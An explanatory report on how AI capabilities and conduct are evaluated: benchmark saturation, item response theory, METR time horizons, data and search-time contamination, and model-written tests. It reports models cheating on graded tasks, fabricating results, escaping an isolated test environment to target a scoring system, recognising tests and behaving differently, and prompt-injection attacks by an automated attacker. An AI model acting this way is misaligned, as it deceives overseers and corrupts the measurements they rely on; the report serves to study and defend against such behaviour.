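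**Generated variants** take little work once someone has written the program that produces them. The program can create refund cases with two interacting rules, then five, then ten, and compute the answers. But a model that has learned the general procedure, or can write its own program to follow it, may solve all of them. Adding irrelevant details also lowers scores, but that tests whether the model can ignore distractions.

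**Newly collected problems**, such as this month's exam questions or software bugs, mainly protect against leaked answers. New problems from a school maths exam are no harder than old ones unless the exam has become harder. The evaluator also has to pay to collect and check new problems every time.

**Contests** have no fixed maximum, because a better opponent makes the test harder. The evaluator has to keep finding better opponents and play enough rounds for a precise result. That result shows only how a model does against those opponents. In one kind of contest, an attacker tries to get forbidden help from a model over several turns, adjusting its strategy to the replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attack in a given number of attempts, so testers can make the test harder by allowing more attempts.

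A contest can still saturate if the opponent stays the same. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for OpenAI's models before Astra. OpenAI had used GPT-Red to train Astra, so evaluators need some opponents that the model hasn't trained against.

A test can also stay difficult if models have to beat people who keep improving. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR had six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR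 estimates, very roughly, that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement. This test measures how much a model improves something, not just whether it passes, and it gets harder with every new record. But it is expensive and covers only one narrow kind of work.

### Hard cases from real use

A company with a popular product can also collect conversations that its models handled badly. The company doesn't have to invent these cases, but someone still has to judge what a good response would have been.

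OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's standard test of requests for disallowed content had become so easy for recent models that it "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes". OpenAI replaced it with Production Benchmarks, which cover the same kind of request but use longer conversations representative of those with real users. According to later system cards, OpenAI built the set around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses.

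OpenAI points out that error rates on Production Benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is as difficult as those in the benchmark, and a model mishandles 20% of the difficult ones and 0.01% of the rest. Its error rate is 20% on the benchmark but about 0.03% in ordinary traffic.

OpenAI estimated the ordinary rate of violations by taking a sample of past conversations with GPT-5.5, having GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelling the violations automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. This simulation is better than the Production Benchmarks for estimating how often users will see a bad reply, but the benchmarks are better for testing whether a new model has improved on difficult requests.

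Choosing test cases because a model failed them also makes comparisons with that model unfair. Suppose models A and B each consistently mishandle 10% of difficult conversations, and that their failures are unrelated. On a set made entirely of A's failures, A will score zero and B will score 90%. A company that builds its test from an old model's failures can therefore report progress even if the new model is no better. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in a different test, where it generated attacks designed to defeat earlier models, and says those models' lower scores were to be expected.

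Collecting failures from several developers' models would make the comparison fairer. These cases, like any chosen because models failed them, also need checking for wrong answer keys.

### Which items separate models?

Item response theory, which researchers developed for educational testing, gives a way to work out how hard an item should be. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

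*p* = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's ability and *D* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. With *a* = 1, the chance is 88% for a model two units above the item's difficulty and 12% for a model two units below it. A larger *a* makes the probability rise more steeply with ability, so the item better distinguishes models of similar ability. If *a* is negative, better models fail the item more often, which is a good reason to check its answer key.

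The amount that one answer reveals about a model's ability is called the item's information:

information = *a*² × *p*(1 − *p*).

For a given *a*, an item gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of success, where *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25. At 98%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0196, about a thirteenth as much. A hundred items that a model gets right 98% of the time therefore give about as much information as eight that it gets right half the time.

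The formula is symmetrical, so items that a model gets right 2% of the time are as uninformative as items it gets right 98% of the time. Making a test as hard as possible is therefore a mistake if its purpose is to rank current models. The best frontier model scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, so the test showed that people were far ahead but was of little use for ranking the models.

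A dataset with a fixed number of items has to trade precision against range. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, items of similar difficulty give precise measurements over a narrow range of ability. Items of varied difficulty cover a wider range, but the results are noisier because there are fewer items at each level. A developer choosing between two similar models might want the narrow, precise test, while a benchmark meant to last several years needs the wider range.

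### How Epoch AI joins benchmarks together

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same formula for whole benchmarks. *C* is a model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty, and the formula predicts the model's score on the benchmark. Epoch AI combined 41 benchmarks this way in a 2026 version of the index.

Some models have been tested on more than one benchmark, so the benchmarks can be placed on a common scale and used to compare models that have none in common. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope (*a*) of 0.1, and one model scores 80% on X and 40% on Y. Solving the formula for *C* − *D* puts the model 14 points above X's difficulty and 4 points below Y's, so Y is 18 points harder than X. Now suppose an old model was tested only on X and scored 50%, while a new model was tested only on Y and scored 70%. The old model's capability equals X's difficulty, and the new model's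 is 8 points above Y's, so the new model is 18 + 8 = 26 points ahead of the old one.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, along with their uncertainty. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. It sets the scale by arbitrarily fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The benchmarks' slopes differ a lot. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but a model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. WeirdML therefore stays useful over a wider range of models, while ARC-AGI is better at distinguishing between models whose ability is close to its difficulty.

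The index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, says this is "of course not the case", but defends the assumption as the simplest one to try first and reports that the results appear consistent with experts' assessments. However, a model that is excellent in one specialty and poor elsewhere may get a low score. The assumption is less accurate when people are on the same scale, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore tries scoring each test-taker on four abilities instead of one.

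The formula also assumes that scores can approach 100%, which isn't true of a benchmark with many wrong answer keys.

### Measuring difficulty in human hours

Epoch AI works out a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. METR instead bases the difficulty of a task on how long people take to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people take one hour and four hours, the length is two hours.
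2. An agent running on the model attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours, and each doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success. The odds are even for a four-hour task, 4 to 1 in favour for a one-hour task (80%) and 4 to 1 against for a 16-hour task (20%). The model's 80% time horizon is therefore one hour. (The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.)

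METR measures task length in hours, which have no upper limit, so it can keep adding longer tasks to the same scale. But to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and that METR's estimate for it was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

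METR had already tried to raise the difficulty ceiling of its task suite. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and the number estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This made the time-horizon estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates were typically twice as long as the real times, the horizons of the strongest models would be up to twice as long as they should be. Measuring the times is expensive. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for the speedrun, timing three people on one 40-hour task would cost $18,000, and more if some of them failed.

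The choice of people also matters. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls METR's human sample "exceedingly small" and biased, and the tasks unrealistic. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. It also thinks its human completion times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day.

Length explains only part of a task's difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of those lasting four to eight. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code. A 12-hour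 horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of all 12-hour jobs.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, for example. Such tasks may stay difficult for longer, but they are harder to mark.

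### A dataset with room to grow

An evaluator can plan for harder items from the start. Suppose the shop builds a refund test with 100 items in each of three bands. The easy cases depend on one rule, the medium cases on two rules that interact, and the hard cases on exceptions and incomplete records. In trials with several models, the bands' estimated difficulties are 0, 2 and 4, with *a* = 1 for every item. The table gives three models' expected scores and the standard error of each model's estimated ability.

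| Model's ability | Easy | Medium | Hard | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 0.16 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% | 0.28 |

The test measures the first two models with about the same precision, but the third with much less. A fourth band of 100 items with a difficulty of 6 would bring the third model's standard error back down to 0.16. The shop should therefore have the new band ready by the time the best model reaches 88% on the hard band.

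Writing and checking the new band takes time, so the shop has to start before the band is needed. How long before depends on how fast models are improving, which is easiest to calculate with log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). The top score on SWE-bench Verified went from 40% to 80% in about a year, a rise of 1.8 in log-odds. If models improve at that rate and the new band takes six months, the best score on the current hard band will rise by 0.9 in log-odds while the shop works. To have the new band ready when that score reaches 88% (log-odds of 2), the shop should start when it reaches 75% (log-odds of 1.1).

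On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score went from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. At that rate, the shop would have to start when the best model reached only 30%. (Corrections to the benchmark account for some of that rise, so this is a cautious estimate.)

The shop also needs to compare results between versions, so it could keep 20 items from each band unchanged and replace the others. Suppose a model scores 73% on the shared items both times, but its score on the other items falls from 73% in the first version to 62% in the second. Because the model did equally well on the shared items, the drop means that the new items are harder than those they replaced, by about 0.5 in log-odds. The shop can allow for this when it compares other models across the two versions.

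Changing the mix of tasks can change the results. When METR switched to a new suite, its estimate of the time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

An evaluator can also rerun old models on the new version. OpenAI reruns earlier models for its system cards and warns against direct comparisons with scores from previous cards, because its datasets, policies and graders change. But old models can become unavailable. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, partly because the public could no longer use some of the others. If both versions share some items, an evaluator can use those items to compare a new model with one that nobody can run any more.

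The shared items also have to change eventually, because items that every recent model gets right can't link recent versions. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, compared models from two eras. It used only ten benchmarks as anchors, chosen because they connected the eras and still separated recent models. The shop could likewise add 20 items from each new band to the shared set before it retires the easiest ones.

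Each link between versions adds error. If every link has an independent standard error of 0.1, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 0.2. Keeping shared items for longer reduces the number of links, but the items then have more chances to leak, and a leak would spoil every comparison that depends on them.

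## What if the model can find the answers, exploit the grader or recognise the test?

Evaluators have long relied on a few simple practices. Many publish their benchmark with a canary string, a unique marker that developers can search for to remove test items from their training data. Some encode the answer key so that web scrapers don't collect readable answers. Evaluators also trust a short program to count the right answers, and they test a model's conduct in invented scenarios, such as one where a manager at a fictional firm asks for something improper.

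These practices suit a model that only reads the question and replies. A canary string can't stop a model from finding the test item on the web during the test, and encoding can't stop a model that can write a decoding program. A simple grader is safe only if the model can't tamper with it or exploit its weaknesses. An invented scenario shows how a model ordinarily behaves only if the model doesn't notice that the scenario is invented, or notices and behaves as it usually would.

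### Answers in the training data

Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data, but they can write a new test that closely matches an old one and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, that matched the old ones in number of steps and size of answer. When other annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved about as many new problems as old ones in 15 minutes.

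Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families had a gap at almost every size, and the models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. (With sets of this size, a model that gets 80% right would show a gap of up to about 3 points by chance, so small amounts of memorization could have gone unnoticed.)

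The developers of the leading models may have been more careful about their training data, or the models may have been good enough at school maths that having seen the problems made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

A leak raises a score only on items that the model would otherwise get wrong:

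inflation = share of items leaked × (accuracy on them with the leak − accuracy on them without it).

If 20% of a test leaks to a model that would have got 95% of those questions right anyway, the leak adds at most one percentage point to its score. If the model would have got only 10% of them right, the leak adds up to 18 points. Leaks can therefore inflate scores most on difficult tests, which are the ones evaluators need most.

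### What a private test set can't prevent

Keeping the items secret seems the obvious remedy, but Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that it closes only one of five routes by which answers reach a model. Suppose an evaluator writes a private test about which genes cause which rare diseases. Secrecy keeps the questions themselves out of the training data, including in paraphrased form. (Paraphrases matter because they get past filters that look for matching words. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which training on rephrased items raised a 13-billion-parameter model's scores to GPT-4's level.)

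If the evaluator based the questions on published case reports, the model may have read them. If a question asks the model to predict a discovery from older evidence, the model may already have read about the discovery. The model may also have practised on so many questions with the same pattern that it can answer a new one without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. To check for this, an evaluator can change names and numbers or add irrelevant details, and see whether the score falls by more than chance would explain. Finally, the model may find the answer during the test.

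Reading the case reports beforehand contaminates a test of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar diagnosis, but it is legitimate preparation for a test of its knowledge of the medical literature.

### Answers found during the test

Research agents that search the web can come across a public benchmark while being tested on it. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. A second model read the pages the agent visited and judged whether they gave away the answer. Measured against human labels on one of the sets, this check caught 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

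| Benchmark | Published | Questions tested | Agent found the question with its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 2,089 | 24% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 2021 | 544 | 8% |
| Medbullets | 2025 | 298 | 3% |
| MedQA | 2021 | 1,273 | 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical questions | 2025 | 149 | 2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | 2,450 | 1% |

MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites copy such questions widely. The agent got about 95% of the leaked MedMCQA questions right. Excluding them would lower its score on the set from 87% to about 85%.

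Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, but the evidence for that figure is weak. It matches a gap on Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those for which its searches returned no site associated with benchmarks. This comparison assumes that the two sets of questions were equally hard, and on MedQA and MedMCQA the agent scored higher on the subset than on the full set. The agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, so unless the check missed others, those leaks can have added no more than two points.

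A high leak rate doesn't always mean a badly inflated score. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and the answer. But it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so there was very little room for the leaks to raise its score.

BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, poses a harder problem because agents can't take it without searching. In 2026 Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection program found solutions reached by unintended routes, which the original program had missed. It flagged 11 such solutions for a version with several agents working together. When Anthropic blocked the leaking sources and reran those problems, the agents still solved 8 of the 11, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

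Anthropic made the same correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved only 5 of its 11 flagged problems again. Its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. These changes are small, but they show that an evaluator can check for leaks before publishing a score and still miss some.

### Which protections help?

A private test set reveals memorization well, as GSM1k did, but it is never completely secret. To test a company's model, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the company's servers. They believed companies don't usually train on such material, but held back a few extra questions in case one did. It is also unclear whether secrecy delays saturation, because Akhtar and colleagues had few private benchmarks to compare.

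Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from checking its answer key. Delayed release is a compromise. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k when three open models of separate origin had reached 95% on it, or in June 2025, whichever came first. By then the test would be of little use for comparing new models, so releasing it would do little harm. Fixing the conditions in advance also stops an evaluator from hiding a doubtful key indefinitely. The plan is sensible, but the GSM1k study can't show how much protection a delay gives.

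Refreshing the items regularly should help against both memorization and searching, because a new question takes time to spread. The two sets with the fewest leaks in the table are from 2025, which gives this some support. But Medbullets, also cited to 2025, leaked about as often as the much older MedQA, so how widely people copy a question may matter as much as its age. New items also don't help if the model has mastered their pattern. Researchers could get clear evidence by giving the same agent new items on the day of their release and again every few months, along with an unpublished control set.

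Restricting internet access is the most direct defence against leaks during a test. When Wang and colleagues turned off web search for Tongyi Deep Research, its MedMCQA score fell from 87% to 72%. Leaked answers explain only part of that drop, because with search on, the agent still scored about 85% on the questions whose answers it hadn't found. Most of the rest presumably came from losing the legitimate benefit of looking things up, which research agents are meant to do.

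One compromise is to let the agent search only selected sources. Valyu Deep Research appears to draw on restricted or curated sources such as PubMed, the database of medical papers, and found no leaked answers to the 100 MedQA questions. But its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Evaluators therefore have to choose the permitted sources separately for each test. Wang and colleagues recommend having every agent search the same closed collection of documents, which would also make comparisons fairer.

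Telling the model not to look for the answers doesn't replace these measures. Angulo and colleagues don't count such an instruction as a control, because the result would then depend on whether the model obeys it.

Models can escape even a closed environment. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that they were targeting the scoring system. The investigators also found that the transcripts had been altered. To check whether a capable agent stayed inside its environment, an evaluator therefore needs records that the agent can't reach, such as a log of network traffic kept on another machine.

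Because these leaks depend on what one model did in one run, the people who built the benchmark can't certify that a score is free of them. The evaluator has to report it with each score, and few do. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. In 21 of them the model had some way to obtain answers during the test, and only one of the 21 fully described its controls. (Their two coders often disagreed about whether this category applied to a document, so the count is rough.)

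### How to score a cheating attempt

An agent can also get a better mark without learning the answer, by exploiting how the grader works. Angulo and colleagues keep this separate from contamination because the remedies differ. Isolation keeps answers away from a model, but a faulty grader has to be redesigned. In both cases, the success looks like any other, and the evaluator has to decide what to do with it.

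In June 2026 that decision determined the result of an important test. METR (2026) set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run in the same harness.

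| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The last estimate would put it far ahead of both. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

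The rule for counting cheating attempts affects an ordinary success rate much less than a time horizon. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 45 succeed honestly, 15 succeed by cheating and 40 fail. Its score is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 53% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon depends heavily on the few longest tasks, and when METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of these.

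Each rule suits a different question. Someone who wants the model to do work as requested should count cheating as failure. This may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. Counting cheating as success gives at best an upper limit on that ability. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't solve, but it might well cheat more when it is stuck.

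It is better to close the loophole and rerun the task, as Anthropic did with BrowseComp, than to mark the answer wrong. Opus 4.6's agents solved 8 of their 11 flagged problems without the leaks, so the score fell by 0.24 points. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9. However, rerunning costs money, and the model may find another loophole.

An evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the results can choose the conclusion too. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is over 20 times the lowest, so a developer could advertise 270 hours and a competitor could quote 11. METR avoided this by having a standard rule and publishing the alternatives beside it. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

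Evaluators also have to define cheating beforehand and tell the agent what is off limits. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy on τ²-bench. If the task is to help the customer within the written policy, finding the loophole is good work. Evaluators can't fairly choose whether to call it cheating or ingenuity based on which suits the result.

No rule helps if the evaluator doesn't notice the cheating. Someone has to read the transcripts, or check a sample by hand after a program has read them. As with faulty program tests, the successes deserve the most attention. If a model gets 15 successes by cheating and the evaluators catch 12, the other three still count as honest. On a test with a few very long tasks, three false successes could change the result greatly.

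METR believes that the wording of the task and of the harness's prompts affects how often a model cheats. OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results during internal use, and says that such behavior can be more pronounced when the system prompt emphasizes persistence. A line that developers added to stop an older model from giving up might therefore encourage a newer one to finish by cheating.

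### Can models tell that it is a test?

A model may be able to recognise a test when asked, may say unprompted that it is being tested, or may act differently because it recognises the test. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measured whether a model can recognise an evaluation when asked. The company showed GPT-5.2 records of conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The model labelled nearly 100% of the records from traditional tests such as SWE-bench as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real use. This doesn't show that the model was checking for this unprompted while it fixed software bugs.

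Evaluators search models' written reasoning to see what comes up unprompted. For its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI had another model look for "metagaming", which means reasoning about being graded, rewarded or monitored. This is broader than recognising a test, because such reasoning can also occur during training or real work. GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed more than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's evaluations, particularly on impossible coding tasks.

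Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, got an apparently opposite result. According to the news site Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. Both findings can be true because Apollo used its own scenarios and counted a narrower kind of remark.

The drop from 43% to 16% could mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests, or that it recognised as many but mentioned it less. OpenAI also tests whether models can control what appears in their reasoning when instructed to, for example by avoiding certain words. With reasoning about 5,000 tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 0.4%. Success is still rare, so deliberate concealment on a large scale seems unlikely, but a model could also recognise a test and not mention it without trying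 to hide anything.

### Does recognising a test change the model's behavior?

On many tests, recognition shouldn't matter. Recognising that a maths problem comes from a benchmark doesn't help a model solve it, unless the model has memorised the answer. Recognition is a bigger concern when a test measures conduct, since a model could behave well because it suspects it is being tested.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it classifies as tests and 5% of those it classifies as real. If it recognises 90% of an evaluator's scenarios as tests, the evaluator will measure a misbehavior rate of 1.4%. If it mistakes only 5% of its real work for tests, the rate in actual use will be 4.8%, more than three times as high. Tests can also overstate misbehavior. OpenAI points out that a model may act carelessly because it classifies its surroundings as a toy environment where it can do no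 real damage.

This effect is hard to estimate by comparing the scenarios that the model recognised as tests with those it didn't, because the recognised scenarios are probably also cruder, and cruder scenarios may elicit less misbehaviour. A proper experiment would compare the model's behaviour on two versions of each scenario that differ only in the clues that it is a test. Such pairs are hard to write because removing a clue often changes the task as well. An evaluator could instead tell the model outright that the situation is real or that it is a test, though the model may not treat the statement as true.

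The measurements of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol are not experiments of this kind. OpenAI came closest when it had the monitoring model rate, from 0 to 100, how badly metagaming undermined each result, including whether the model would have acted differently without it. But the monitor only interpreted the model's written reasoning, and a model can write "this looks like a test" without changing what it does. OpenAI cautions that such a judgement can't establish cause and effect.

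OpenAI suggests treating evaluations with a lot of metagaming much like contaminated ones, which seems a reasonable precaution. A good result on such a test is weaker evidence that the model behaves well, though it doesn't suggest the model behaves badly.

### Tests built from real use

One way to avoid the problem is to give the model situations that really occurred. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, which it used for the harassment forecast described earlier, a new model writes its own final reply to past conversations with an older model. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones. The system card for GPT-5.6 also reports very little metagaming in simulated conversations.

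Realism is useful only if it improves predictions, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of unwanted behavior and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. They also looked back at earlier models. When the rate of a behavior changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts.

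But for GPT-5.4 the simulation did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. It did better for 11 of the 20 behaviors, mostly those that changed a lot. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model misrepresents how it used a tool. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

The difficult prompts also came from real conversations, so their poor record is probably due to how OpenAI selected them rather than to models recognising them as tests.

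Privacy limits what developers can replay. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and removed identifying details first. Williams and colleagues also left out business accounts, temporary chats and traffic from other companies' software. They excluded conversations with attached files for technical reasons. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how the model treats a company's confidential documents. Outside researchers can't see the conversations. When OpenAI tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

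OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, simulating a million has only about a 10% chance of producing even one case. Past conversations also lack requests that people will make only once they have a better model. For rare but serious failures, evaluators still have to invent scenarios, even though the model may recognise them as tests.

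Agents are harder to simulate because their actions have consequences. A shop could replay last month's refund requests with a new model, but it can't let the model send the money again. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model asked to pick the real record from each pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had access to the original code and a database of past tool responses, the judge chose the simulated record 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figure was 42%, so some signs of the simulation remained.

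Tests built from real use are also hard to repeat. In its system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI says the results reflect one point in time because the traffic and the software for processing it keep changing. By GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. A developer could make scores comparable by replaying one fixed sample of conversations with every new model. But over time, like an ordinary benchmark, the sample would become less like current use and more likely to end up in some model's training data.

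## Can models write and grade the tests?

When no past conversation provides a suitable test, someone has to write the items. If the replies are open-ended, someone also has to grade them. Models can do both jobs far more cheaply than people can.

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure how often a model flatters its users. One item might be:

> I've written a returns policy for my shop and I'm really proud of it! Customers get 14 days from the date they order to send things back. Delivery takes up to three weeks. Is it ready to publish?

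An honest reply points out that some customers will run out of time before their parcel arrives, while a flattering one praises the policy and tells the owner to publish it.

### From one item to a dataset

To get several hundred items like this from a model, a team could work through these steps:

1. Define the behavior. "Praises the user's work" is a bad definition of flattery, because some work deserves praise. "Makes the work out to be better than it is" is closer.
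2. Have the model write varied items, with different subjects, stakes and kinds of user. Some items should contain good work, or a model that finds fault with everything will get a perfect score.
3. Remove duplicates. If the model turns the shop into a bakery and the 14 days into 10, the trap is still the same. A program can flag similar wording, but a person or another model has to notice when two differently worded items set the same trap.
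4. Check the labels. A second model works out what is wrong with the user's work, if anything, without seeing the label. People settle the disagreements.
5. Have people read a random sample from every subject, including items on which the models agreed.

Like MGSM's translated questions, near-duplicates make a dataset look bigger than it is. If *n* items come in groups of *m* near-copies, and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, the set gives about as much information as

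*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

separate items. With 500 items in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the set is worth about 167.

### The model-written datasets of 2022

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues used a language model to generate 154 evaluation datasets, including some on sycophancy, in which a model repeats a user's views back to them. Crowd workers rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels.

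Agreement on the labels was high, but some of the items were flawed. Reviewers later went through about 24,500 questions from the part of the collection on risks from advanced AI. People had written roughly a third of these and models the rest. Some of the model-written items had no question, some appeared more than ten times, and some had "(CORRECT)" printed beside an option.

The two kinds of question also gave different results. Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions about power-seeking and 88% of the model-written ones. The reviewers found that the answer key for power-seeking was reversed, so if the 88% comes from the uncorrected key, the real figure is 12%.

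### Petri and Bloom

Newer tools generate whole conversations. With the tool described in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed instruction. An auditor model then plays the user and imitates any tools the tested model calls. If one approach isn't working, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A third model grades the transcript on 36 qualities, such as whether the tested model deceived the user.

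Petri is a tool for exploring model behavior. Anthropic released it with 111 seed instructions and results for 14 models, but warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms because they depend on how many of the seeds prompt the behavior in question.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool of the same name that measures how often a chosen behavior occurs. The evaluator supplies a definition of the behavior and, if available, some example conversations. A model works out what the behavior looks like and invents scenarios that might bring it out. Another model plays the user in each scenario, and a grader scores the conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. One of the test suites released with Bloom measures "delusional sycophancy", which is related to the flattery in the shop example but more extreme.

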